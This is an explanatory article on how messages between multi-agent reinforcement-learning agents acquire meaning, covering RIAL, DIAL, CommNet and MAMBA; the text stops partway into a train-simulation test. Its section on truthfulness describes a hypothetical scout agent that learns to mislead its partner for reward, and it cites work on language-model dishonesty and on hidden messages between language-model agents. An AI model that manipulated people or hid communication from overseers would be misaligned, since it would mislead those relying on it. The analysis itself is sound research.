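# Representational and goal-directed messages between reinforcement-learning agents

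## How a message between learning agents gets its meaning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. An agent chooses its actions from its observations using a policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Agents often observe only part of the situation. This is called partial observability, and it is one of the main reasons for letting agents send each other messages. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared the available methods and found none that was best for every problem.

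The designer gives the agents a channel and a set of symbols, which have no meanings or rules of use before training, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. Training can give the symbols meaning in two ways. A goal-directed message gets its content from the task reward, as the sender's network changes until it sends whatever has led to reward. A representational message gets its content from a task of description or prediction, such as reconstructing the sender's observation from the symbol, and the sender gets no reward for the message's effect on the listener. Egorov and Shpilman (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the two kinds "goal-oriented" and "reward-agnostic". The networks may be identical in both cases, with only the training signal differing.

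### A scout, a driver and two roads

Suppose a scout on a hill can see which of two roads is clear, and a driver in the valley has to pick one. Each road is equally likely to be the clear one. The scout can send the driver a 0 or a 1. If the driver takes the clear road, both get a reward of 1; otherwise both get nothing.

The philosopher David Lewis set out games of this form in 1969. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 publications, says they have shaped much of the research on languages that arise between artificial agents. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes this two-state version and notes that it has two perfect solutions. In one, 0 goes with the left road and 1 with the right, and the other swaps them. Neither is better, so chance events early in training determine which one the agents learn.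 Under either code, a symbol carries one bit, which is exactly enough to identify the clear road.

Freeborn describes the learning using urns. The scout has an urn for each road that might be clear, and each urn starts with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1. The driver has an urn for each symbol, which starts with one "left" ball and one "right" ball. The scout draws a ball from the urn for the road it sees is clear and sends the symbol on the ball. The driver then draws from the urn for that symbol and takes the road marked on the ball. If the driver gets through, each of them puts the ball back and adds another like it. Early successes happen by chance, but each one makes the same combination of draws more likely in later rounds.

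Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, report a 2009 proof that this crude procedure eventually reaches a perfect code when there are two states, two symbols and two acts. Their own theorems show that with more states it can, with some probability, settle permanently on a flawed code. With three roads and three symbols, for example, two symbols may both come to stand for the first road. That leaves one symbol for the other two roads, and the driver gets through only two times in three.

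A little algebra shows how much the two learners depend on each other. Let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that the scout sends 1 when the left or the right road is clear. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the probabilities that the driver goes left on hearing 1 or 0. The expected reward is

$$J=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_L-p_R)(q_1-q_0).$$

The first bracket is zero if the scout's symbol is unrelated to what it sees, and the second is zero if the driver's choice is unrelated to what it hears. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call it positive signalling when an agent's messages vary with what it observes or does, and positive listening when its behaviour changes with the messages it receives. If either is missing, the pair do no better than a coin toss. While the driver ignores the symbols, no change in the scout's signalling affects the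 reward, so the scout has nothing to learn from. Likewise, the driver has nothing to learn from while the scout's symbols are unrelated to what it sees.

At this stage the pair lack grounding, a stable link between a message and something in the world that the listener can learn. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, regard this as a key reason why independent agents so often fail to communicate, since they are very unlikely to find a consistent code by chance and be rewarded for it.

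An agent can learn to signal even when no other agent is listening. Lowe and colleagues trained agents on small matrix games with a message channel, and in some runs an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. The signalling was a by-product of the task and the network's design. A correlation between messages and the sender's situation is therefore weak evidence of communication. A better test is to change the message and see whether the listener's behaviour changes.

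### The two training signals

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the scout's message network, $o$ for its observation and $m$ for the symbol it sends. Training changes $\theta$ for one of two ends:

$$\text{goal-directed: raise } J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R]$$

$$\text{representational: lower } L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o-\hat o(m)\rVert^2$$

$R$ is the total reward, and $\hat o(m)$ is an attempt by a second network, the decoder, to rebuild the observation from the symbol alone. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code, joined to a decoder that rebuilds the input.

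The usual way to raise $J$ is a policy gradient, which treats sending a symbol as one more action:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m\mid o)\,Q(o,m)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(m\mid o)$ is the probability of sending $m$ after seeing $o$, and $Q$ estimates the reward that follows. Symbols that came before a good result become more likely to be sent in that situation. The road enters the formula only through what the driver does, and no term compares the symbol with the road.

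$L$ does not depend on the driver. With the best possible decoder, the scout can recover the clear road from its own symbol with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|p_L-p_R|$, which does not contain $q$, so the scout could perfect its code without a driver present. The encoder and decoder also have to agree with each other, but both belong to the scout, and the right answer is available at every step. The driver still has to learn from its own reward which symbol is which. Reconstruction also does not account for relevance. If the scout can also see sheep and symbols are scarce, lowering $L$ may lead it to use those symbols to describe sheep.

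Reward-trained codes have a different weakness. They carry information that earns reward, which is sometimes not the information researchers expected. Lazaridou and Baroni recount an experiment in which two agents earned reward when the receiver picked the right one of two photographs, drawn from about 500 kinds of object. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) then tested such agents on blobs of random noise, and the agents did nearly as well as on photographs. The agents probably used the symbols to compare shallow visual properties of the two images, not to name categories such as "dog" or "car".

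In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025) tested a task very similar to the scout and driver under both signals. Two agents each choose left or right, and only one of them sees which is correct. Each earns 1 for its own right choice and loses 0.1 for a wrong one, so the informed agent gains nothing by sharing. If the uninformed agent guesses, it earns 0.45 on average, and the pair earns 1.45. Agents that learned messages as rewarded actions did no better than agents with no channel. Agents that learned messages by reconstruction came close to the maximum of 2. Their performance dropped sharply when the experimenters replaced the messages with random ones, which shows that the uninformed agent was using the messages it received.

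The failure follows from the algebra. With separate rewards, the informed agent's reward does not depend on the other agent's choice, so the slope of that reward with respect to its symbols is zero. The informed agent therefore has no incentive to inform or mislead the other. When Yoshida and Taniguchi rewarded both agents only if both chose correctly, reward-trained messages also worked, though they took longer to learn and ended somewhat lower.

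How separate the two signals are depends on which parts of the agent each one trains. Yoshida and Taniguchi block the reward's gradients from reaching the message module. Lin and colleagues train the reconstruction loss jointly with the policy loss and use a single image encoder for both messages and actions, so reward can shape the features that the messages encode.

Communications engineers use "goal-oriented" in a related but different sense, to mean sending only what the receiver's task requires (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*). *Beyond Transmitting Bits* (Gündüz, Qin and colleagues, 2022) connects the idea to Warren Weaver, who distinguished between transmitting symbols accurately, conveying a meaning, and affecting the receiver's conduct in the desired way. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that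 uses a video feed to avoid pedestrians and doesn't need the picture quality a human viewer would want. By this standard, the scout should send "left" rather than a film of the road. The standard concerns how much a message carries, however the sender was trained. An engineer could write the scout's rule by hand, and a reconstruction-trained scout would also meet the standard if it saw only which road was clear.

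### World models

If fog covers the hill a minute after the scout sees that the left road is clear, an autoencoder that works on the present view can encode only the fog. A world model, which learns to summarise the current situation and predict what the agent will observe next, can encode more than the fog.

*Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) describes a common network design. At each step, the network updates a memory of past observations and actions. It uses this memory to predict a compact internal code for the present, called the latent state, and then corrects the latent state with the new observation. It uses the memory and the latent state together to predict the observation, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Training reduces the errors in these predictions, and the agent can afterwards practise on sequences that the network generates. A message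 drawn from the latent state can convey that the left road was clear a minute ago and probably still is.

Training a world model to predict reward is different from training it to raise reward. The model scores as well for correctly predicting a bad result as for correctly predicting a good one. Its training pushes the latent state to encode whatever the reward depends on, but does not favour messages that increase reward.

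Takayama and colleagues tested such messages in a game where one agent watches a falling object, hidden for part of its fall, and another must move underneath it. The watcher receives no reward. The catcher's typical return was 28.5 with latent-state messages, 5.9 for agents that had world models but no channel, and 5.5 with an earlier method that builds messages from the current observation. The comparison with the earlier method does not isolate the effect of the messages, because that method also learns its actions without a world model. The researchers did not analyse what the messages contained.

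### Truthful, accurate, honest, manipulative

A message is truthful if a listener who knows the code can recover from it what the sender observed, and accurate if it matches the world. A message can be truthful but inaccurate when the sender relies on a faulty instrument. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wind gauge that has jammed and always shows "no wind". A weather station that passes on this reading is truthful but, on a windy day, inaccurate. Truthfulness in this sense does not require intent, so a thermometer is truthful too.

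For a message to be honest, the sender must also hold a belief, have been able to send a different message, and send the one that matches the belief. In the same example, suppose an AI weather reporter learns that the gauge has jammed. If it is capable, it stops repeating the reading and answers from its other data. That answer can be honest and is more likely to be accurate, but a listener can no longer recover the reading from it.

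*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between honesty and accuracy in language models. It checks honesty by comparing a model's statement with the belief the model gives when it is not under pressure to lie, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to make the receiver accept that statement as true. Larger models in its tests were more accurate but no more honest. Terms vary between authors, and *Truthful AI* (2021) uses "truthful" for statements that match the world, which is accuracy in the terms above.

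A scout that is only an autoencoder can hardly be called honest or dishonest. Its symbols can be accurate, but only in the way a thermometer reading can. The question of honesty is harder to settle for a scout that has a world model and a separate, reward-trained rule for choosing symbols, because its latent state works something like a belief and its messages could differ from that state.

A message is manipulative if it changes the listener's behaviour to the sender's gain and the listener's loss. Suppose the scout collects a toll whenever the driver goes left, whether or not the road is clear. If the driver has already learned to trust the code, a scout trained on this reward will learn to send "left" whatever it sees. The message will still be accurate half the time, but otherwise the driver will pay the toll and get stuck.

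*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on deception between artificial agents, uses a stricter definition, in which the sender must expect to benefit from a specifically false inference by its victim. A definition based only on gain and loss also covers a sender that misleads by leaving things out. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A researcher can determine incentives and harm from the rewards, but intent and covertness, which the gain-and-loss definition does not require, are much harder to establish in a small trained network.

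The toll-collecting scout can mislead the driver because its messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't reduce its reward or commit it to anything, and the driver can't check them. A separate theory covers when such messages can still be truthful, but this scout could easily lose its advantage. Once it sends "left" every time, the symbol carries no information. A driver that keeps learning would do better to always turn right and save the toll, and the scout would then collect nothing.

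## RIAL, DIAL and CommNet: messages learned from task reward

In 2016, two groups of researchers used task reward to train neural networks to work out their own messages. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced two methods, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) and differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced a network called CommNet. In all three, every agent receives the same reward, so a sender gains nothing by misleading its teammates, and the hard part is establishing a shared code.

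### RIAL and DIAL

RIAL builds on Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total reward that would follow from each thing an agent could do. At every step, the network takes in the agent's observation, the incoming message, the agent's last action and message, and a memory of earlier steps. It outputs one estimate for each possible action and one for each possible message. The agent usually takes the action and sends the message with the highest estimates, but occasionally chooses at random to discover alternatives. It then moves its estimate for the message it sent towards the sum of the reward it received and its estimate for the next step.

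This procedure doesn't show the sender how the listener understood the message. If the scout sends 1 and the driver ends up on the blocked road, the scout's estimate for 1 falls, whether the driver misread the symbol, ignored it or was exploring at random.

DIAL lets the listener's errors correct the sender directly. During training the sender doesn't pick a symbol. Its network outputs a real number $m$, and the listener's network receives $\hat m=\text{Logistic}(m+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and the logistic function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. When the listener misjudges the reward its action will bring, by an amount $\Delta Q$, the chain rule shows how the sender's parameters $\theta$ contributed to the error:

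$$\frac{\partial(\Delta Q)^2}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial(\Delta Q)^2}{\partial\hat m}\,\frac{\partial\hat m}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}.$$

After training, the agents drop the noise and send 1 if $m$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise prepares them for this rounding because it distorts mid-range values more than values near 0 or 1, so the networks learn to send values close to those extremes.

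Foerster and colleagues explain why DIAL can start learning where RIAL stalls, and their argument also applies to the scout and driver. Before any code exists, good and bad results follow every symbol equally often, so RIAL's expected correction to the scout is zero. Under DIAL, if the driver goes left and the road is clear, the reward exceeds the driver's estimate, and training shifts the scout's message in whichever direction raises the driver's estimate for "left". If the road is blocked, training shifts the message the other way. The messages for the two situations therefore move apart before the driver's behaviour changes. This works only if the driver's estimates already respond a little to the message, and respond differently for the two roads, as they almost always do in a network with random starting weights.

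DIAL passes the error in the listener's forecast back to the sender, so it trains messages to help the listener predict. This makes it closer to representational training than its reputation suggests, although the listener predicts only task reward. DIAL also requires access to every agent's internals during training. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues object in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this effectively treats several agents as one entity. RIAL's agents can learn separately, each treating the others as part of its environment.

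Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on a riddle. A warden isolates a group of prisoners and each day picks one at random to visit a room with a light switch. The visitor sees the switch, may flip it, and may announce that everyone has visited. The reward is 1 for a correct announcement, -1 for a false one, and 0 if the days run out. The switch is a one-bit message to the next visitor. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), describes a solution in which one prisoner counts the others. Only the counter turns the switch off, and every other prisoner turns it on once.

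With three prisoners and six days, RIAL and DIAL both reached optimal play within 5,000 episodes and did far better than agents without a switch. In the code DIAL found, the switch's position from the third day on showed a visitor whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room. With four prisoners and ten days, DIAL did best when all the prisoners used copies of one network. RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. A single prisoner in that game has $4^{88572}$ possible policies, so blind trial and error is unlikely to find a good one.

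In another of their tasks, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to name its partner's digit after exchanging one bit per step. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn. DIAL's code is as descriptive as one an autoencoder might produce, because this task rewards description.

### CommNet

CommNet removes the separate message altogether. Each agent $j$ of $J$ has a hidden vector $h_j$, which its network computes from what it sees. Before acting, each agent receives the average of the others' vectors and updates its own:

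$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}h_{j'},\qquad h_j^{\text{new}}=f(h_j,c_j).$$

The agents usually do this twice and then choose their actions. A policy gradient trains the actions and is backpropagated through the averages into every agent's network. The messages stay continuous after training rather than being rounded to 0 or 1. Averaging lets agents join or leave freely, but receivers can't tell who sent what unless the vectors encode it.

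Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on a lever game. In each round, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 must each pull one of five levers at the same moment. The reward grows with the number of different levers pulled. Each agent sees only its own identity number, so it can't know which levers the others will choose unless they communicate. CommNet agents trained on reward covered 94% of the levers, against 59% for agents without communication. Five agents pulling at random would cover 67% on average, so the baseline is weak, but CommNet did far better than random too.

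In a harder task, up to ten cars crossed a junction, each seeing only the squares next to it. With the simplest type of network, 20.6% of trials included a collision when the cars could not communicate, 15.8% when they sent discrete symbols learned by policy gradient, and 2.2% when they used CommNet. Most of CommNet's message vectors were close to zero. The others formed clusters that matched particular locations of the sending car, and they tended to coincide with another car braking where the two might have collided. The cars' hidden states varied much more than their messages did, so training on reward had led them to broadcast only a small part of the information they held. CommNet had little advantage on a larger network of four junctions, where the failure rate was 22.5% with CommNet and 26.9% without communication, a gap smaller than the spread between runs.

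### The joint exploration problem

The scout and the driver could each learn only once the other used the symbols, which researchers call the joint exploration problem. When the two roads are equally likely to be clear, the driver can benefit from even slightly consistent symbols. Eccles and colleagues point out that many tasks require more consistency. Suppose the left road is clear on 70% of days, so that a driver who hears nothing should always go left. If a novice scout's symbol matches the clear road 60% of the time, the driver should still go left on hearing "right", because left is clear on 61% of those days. Listening helps only once the symbol is correct more than 70% of the time, and until then the scout gets no signal to improve. Designers also commonly reward some randomness to keep agents exploring, which pushes the scout back towards sending meaningless symbols.

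Eccles and colleagues keep RIAL's separate learners and add two terms to their training. The first promotes positive signalling. Let $x$ be everything the sender has experienced so far in the episode and $H$ be entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A message carries information about $x$ when it is unpredictable overall but predictable given $x$:

$$I(m;x)=H(m)-H(m\mid x).$$

Maximising this directly led to poor solutions. The researchers think the reason is that the slope becomes infinite at the best policies, and that no continuous path connects some good policies to others. They minimise a gentler version instead:

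$$L_{\text{signal}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda H(m)-(H(m\mid x)-H_{\text{target}})^2\big].$$

This asks for a moderate amount of randomness given $x$, typically half the maximum, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two parts. The second term promotes positive listening:

$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\bar\pi(a\mid x')\big|.$$

Here $x$ is the listener's experience and $x'$ is the same experience with the messages blanked out. The policy $\bar\pi$ is a learned estimate of what the listener would do without messages. The term decreases the more the messages change the listener's actions.

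In the scout's game, the expected reward depended on the product $(p_L-p_R)(q_1-q_0)$. The signalling term pushes $p_L$ and $p_R$ apart and the listening term pushes $q_1$ and $q_0$ apart, so each gives the other agent something to learn from. Neither term favours a useful code, so the task reward still has to determine what the messages mean. A scout could satisfy the signalling term by reporting on sheep, and a driver could satisfy the listening term by turning the wrong way. The signalling term resembles an autoencoder's objective, since both train the message to depend on what the sender saw, whatever the listener does with it. Part of the remedy for reward-trained messages is therefore representational training.

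In the first test, a listener had to add two handwritten digits but could see only one of them. The speaker saw the other digit and had 20 symbols available. Without the extra terms, the agents learned to communicate in none of 50 runs. They learned in 88% of runs with the listening term alone, 98% with the signalling term alone, and every run with both. Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, and again no run succeeded. A speaker can earn that reward with messages unrelated to its digit.

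In the second test, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but couldn't reach it. The other agent could reach it but had to search for it. The researchers counted a run as good if it beat the best of 50 runs without a channel.

| Extra training terms | Good runs | Average final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 84% | 14.22 |
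| Both | 94% | 15.14 |

Many of the codes were still poor. In the median run with both terms, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the other three. The extra terms get agents to use the channel but don't ensure that they find the best code.

### Messages about a private goal

A sender may also have private information about its goals. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) gave agents on a flat surface private goals, each consisting of an action, a landmark and the agent that should carry it out. One agent's goal might be for the blue agent to go to the red landmark, but the blue agent couldn't see that goal. All agents shared one reward and had a vocabulary of up to 20 symbols.

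Without communication, the agents headed for the middle of the landmarks and earned an average reward of -0.919 in training. With communication, the average was -0.332 in training and -0.392 at test. Training used a smoothed version of the symbols that gradients could pass through, while the test used discrete symbols.

The streams of symbols specified who should do what, and where. Separate symbols came to stand for actions, landmark colours and agents, and the researchers later labelled one stream "go to, red, blue agent". With two agents, the symbol for "go to" typically came first, because the listener could start moving before it knew the exact destination. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it. These messages are closer to instructions than to reports, since everyone could already see the landmarks. A listener that knew the code could still infer the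 sender's goal from them, and because the agents shared a reward, the sender had no incentive to hide it.

Task reward didn't produce this code alone. Mordatch and Abbeel added a reward for reusing popular symbols, which encouraged a small vocabulary, and found it helpful in more complex settings to reward agents for guessing each other's goals:

$$r_g=-\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert\hat g_{i,j}-g_j\rVert^2,$$

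where $\hat g_{i,j}$ is agent $i$'s guess at agent $j$'s goal $g_j$. This is a reconstruction error like an autoencoder's, except that the decoder sits in the listener. The tidy vocabulary is therefore weak evidence about what task reward produces unaided.

### Testing whether a message has any effect

Researchers assign labels such as "go to" by matching symbols to situations, but a match can arise without communication. This happened in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games, where one network produced both an agent's messages and its actions. The network's hidden layers learned to sort situations by the action they called for, so any message output built on those layers, even an untrained one, would tend to vary with the action. In the smallest games, the statistical link between message and action measured 0.20. It stayed at 0.20 when the researchers replaced every message with a random one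 before it arrived, and fell to 0.03 when separate networks produced actions and messages. The listener had little use for the messages because it could see both players' payoffs.

Their test, the causal influence of communication, holds the game fixed, feeds the listener each possible message in turn, and measures how much its choice of action $a$ depends on the message $m$:

$$\text{CIC}=\sum_{m,a}p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)},\qquad p(a,m)=\pi_{\text{listener}}(a\mid m)\,\pi_{\text{sender}}(m).$$

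Holding the game fixed matters because the best reply to the same message can be "left" in one game and "right" in the next. A tally across games could show no link between messages and actions even if the listener relied on every message. In Lowe and colleagues' experiments, influence was at or very near its minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

Switching the channel off after training is a poorer test, because silence is an unfamiliar input and a network may fail on it even if the messages carried no information. Lowe and colleagues recommend training another set of agents without a channel from the start. Even then, a difference in reward doesn't prove that the messages carried information, since the channel's extra capacity alone may have helped the agents learn, as Lazaridou and Baroni note.

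In Treasure Hunt, Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages with the symbol most closely tied to one tunnel and timed the collector's journey there. In the median run, the average time fell from 101 steps to 36, so the collector was acting on the symbol.

### The family in 2025 and 2026

Learning messages from the team's reward remains common. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) reports that training often uses backpropagation through the whole system. *VQEL* (2025) still divides methods for discrete symbols into policy gradients, which are noisy and unstable, and continuous approximations like DIAL's. The original systems now serve mostly as baselines. In a simulated network-defence task, *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a newer system, CommFormer,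 learned nearly four times faster than DIAL.

Other successors changed which agents receive which messages, and when. TarMAC uses attention to let agents choose whom to address. CommNet's agents broadcast all the time, which can hurt the sender when rewards conflict. IC3Net gives each agent its own reward and a learned switch for staying silent, though *When to Communicate* (2026) reports that the switch behaves erratically during training.

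The joint exploration problem remains. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) compares learned senders with a hand-written one, allowing each exactly two bits per decision. In its most revealing task, two simulated robot arms hold a bar, and only one arm knows which of four targets to aim for. The other can't see the bar, so it can't follow its partner's movements. Each figure below averages 25 runs. ST-DRU is a later variant of DIAL's rounding step.

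| Sender | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.494 |
| ST-DRU | 0.486 |
| DIAL-type channel | 0.562 |
| RIAL | 0.691 |
| DIAL-type channel, starting with a trained listener | 0.857 |
| Hand-written code | 0.936 |

Two bits were enough, since the hand-written code succeeded with them. Of the senders that learned from scratch, only RIAL clearly did better than silence. Giving the DIAL-type sender a listener that already understood the hand-written code closed most of the gap, which suggests that the obstacle was discovering a code. That gain is inflated, because those runs also started with trained movement skills and had twice the total training. Chauhan and Bera tried the signalling and listening terms only on an easier task, so it is unclear whether those terms would help here.

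In that easier task, a drone could see which of four sectors held the goal, and a ground vehicle had to drive there. Every learned method succeeded at least 93% of the time, and RIAL, at 99.8%, did slightly better than Lin and colleagues' autoencoder method. The messages from the DIAL-type channel mixed a report of the goal's sector with an instruction about which direction the vehicle needed to steer.

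Those codes were also private to each pair. Agents that succeeded 98% of the time with their own partners managed 14% with partners from other runs. If two pairs had only swapped their symbols, as in the scout's game, relabelling would let them understand each other, but the best relabelling Chauhan and Bera could construct left at least 77% of the gap in success rates. Where failures must be diagnosable, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) favours hand-designed protocols because people can read and reproduce them.

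In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used averaged vectors, as CommNet did, to pass messages between two frozen language models. They trained the small channel between the models on labelled examples, with no task reward. Each model held one of two facts needed to answer a science question. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with them, and 46.8% when the messages came from other questions. The receiver was therefore using the content of the messages.

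## MAMBA: messages taken from a world model

Agents that learn messages from reward have to invent a code and learn to use it at the same time. In Egorov and Shpilman's MAMBA (Multi-Agent Model-Based Approach), cooperating agents don't have to invent the code, because each one broadcasts the latent state of its world model. The main aim was to reduce the number of steps agents need in the real environment, since agents with a good world model can practise inside it.

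### How the system works

MAMBA extends DreamerV2, a world-model method for single agents. At step $t$, agent $i$ receives the latent states $\mathbf z_{t-1}$ and actions $\mathbf a_{t-1}$ of its teammates from the step before. An attention block, which is a network that learns how much weight to give each teammate, merges them with the agent's own into a single vector $e^i_t$. The agent uses this vector to update its memory $h^i_t$, then combines the memory with its new observation $o^i_t$ to produce a new latent state $z^i_t$:

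$$h^i_t=f(h^i_{t-1},e^i_t),\qquad z^i_t\sim q(z\mid h^i_t,o^i_t).$$

The agent chooses its action based on the memory and the latent state. Another network, the transition predictor $p(\hat z\mid h^i_t)$, predicts the latent state from the memory alone, which lets the model simulate future steps without real observations.

Leaving out the indices, the world model's training loss for one agent at one step is

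$$-\ln p(o\mid h,z)-\ln p(r\mid h,z)-\ln p(\gamma\mid h,z)+\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid h,o)\,\|\,p(\hat z\mid h)\big]-\ln p(a_{\text{last}}\mid h,z).$$

The terms penalise, in order, poor predictions of the observation, the reward $r$ and whether the agent is still in play ($\gamma$); a gap between the latent state and the guess made of it without the observation; and a failure to recover the agent's own last action. The last term keeps each latent state focused on its own agent, so that the team's model can be split between agents.

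The policies learn entirely in imagined rollouts that start from stored real situations. At each step, the current policies pick actions, the transition predictor supplies the next latent states, and the attention block passes these between the imagined agents as messages. Each rollout stops after 15 steps because the model's errors accumulate. A second network, the critic, takes all the agents' latent states as input and estimates future reward, and PPO, a policy-gradient method, updates the policies. These updates do not change the world model.

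When the agents act in the real environment, each runs its own copy of the model and needs only latent states and actions from its teammates. On a large map, an agent can ignore all teammates except its neighbours.

### The size of a message

A latent state consists of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. Picking one of 32 values takes $\log_2 32=5$ bits, so a message takes $32\times5=160$ bits, the size of 20 characters of plain text. By comparison, the scout needed one bit to tell the driver which road was clear. A 160-bit message can take $2^{160}$, or about $10^{48}$, different values, though Egorov and Shpilman describe this as a very limited vocabulary.

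The 160 bits do not include the actions, which the researchers assume teammates can see. If teammates can't see them, each agent must also send its action, which would add three bits for a choice among eight actions.

### Four claims about these messages

Egorov and Shpilman call MAMBA's messages "reward-agnostic" and those of DIAL, CommNet and TarMAC "goal-oriented". They claim that reward-agnostic messages are better suited to describing the environment and goal-oriented ones to describing an agent's task, and they liken this division to one between theories of language. In their view, agents cannot alter reward-agnostic messages to suit their needs, but the messages give an unbiased picture of the sender's state. They add that this prevents agents from using them in mixed-motive settings, since such a message "provides true information about the agent to both allies and competitors".

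The division between environment and task is not clean, because MAMBA's world model also learns to predict reward. In the train simulation described below, a train earns extra reward for moving closer to its destination. To predict that reward, the latent state has to reflect whether the train is heading the right way, which is information about its task. Reward can also influence the code through the listener. Each agent's memory depends on its teammates' latent states, and training minimises the sum of all the agents' losses, so an error in a listener's reward prediction can adjust the sender's code, much as in DIAL. However, nothing in MAMBA trains the latent state to raise reward, so "reward-agnostic" is accurate in that narrower sense.

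The claim that agents cannot alter their messages holds for the network that produces the latent state, because training the policy does not change that network. But the policy can still influence what teammates learn in two ways. First, it chooses the agent's actions, which teammates see and feed into the same attention block as the latent states. Training could therefore favour an action for what it tells others. For example, a scout might learn to step left to mean "left". Second, the policy controls where the agent goes and what it observes. A scout that gained from the driver's ignorance could learn to look away from the road, and its messages would then omit the road without misreporting anything. The claim would also no longer be guaranteed if a designer added a reward-trained module between the latent state and the channel.

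Reward does not bias MAMBA's messages, but they can still be wrong. Suppose a landslide blocks the left road while fog covers the hill. The scout's world model predicts that the road is still clear, and the scout broadcasts a latent state that encodes this prediction. The message matches the scout's internal state but is wrong about the road. Teammates then take it into their own memories, which shape their later messages, so one model's mistake can spread through the team. The training loss also pulls each latent state slightly towards what the memory predicted, which favours expected events over surprising ones.

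A MAMBA message can also fail to be truthful, because a listener can't always recover the sender's observation from it. The world model rebuilds the observation from the memory and the latent state together, but the agent sends only the latent state, which may leave out information already in the memory. A teammate that has received every earlier message may be able to infer what is missing, but one that has just come into range may not.

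The warning about competitors is sound when a listener can use the information against the sender, sometimes doing serious harm. It is too broad for every setting in which rewards differ. In Yoshida and Taniguchi's experiments, the informed agent gained nothing from sharing, but messages learned by reconstruction still raised the pair's total reward. Those experiments assume that the agents are not in direct competition, so they don't test the warning itself. MAMBA's experiments don't test it either, because they involve only cooperating agents and don't measure whether messages are honest or accurate.

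### Results on StarCraft and trains

Egorov and Shpilman tested MAMBA on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 23 small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit, and the game's own program controls the enemy. The researchers allowed 100,000 steps of real experience on easy maps, 200,000 on hard ones and 500,000 on the hardest. They ran each method three times.

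MAMBA had the highest average win rate on 22 of the 23 maps. The table gives win rates in per cent for some of them. G2A, like CommNet, learns its messages from reward, and it uses attention to pick out relevant teammates. MAPPO's agents send no messages.

| Map | Steps | MAMBA | MAPPO | CommNet | G2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 100,000 | 91 | 64 | 14 | 8 |
| 2s vs 1sc | 100,000 | 98 | 78 | 1 | 11 |
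| 3s vs 3z | 100,000 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bane vs bane | 100,000 | 39 | 93 | 28 | 56 |
| 10m vs 11m | 200,000 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| corridor | 500,000 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6h vs 8z | 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On 11 maps every other method scored zero. The difference is in learning speed, since MAPPO can solve all the maps with much more experience. MAMBA needs less experience but uses extra computing time to train the world model and generate the rollouts.

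The second test was Flatland, a simulation of a rail network in which each agent drives one train to its destination while avoiding collisions. Each episode uses a new network. The baseline was a slightly modified version of the program that won the reinforcement-learning track of a 2020 Flatland competition, and its agents also communicate. In both systems, only neighbouring trains could exchange messages.

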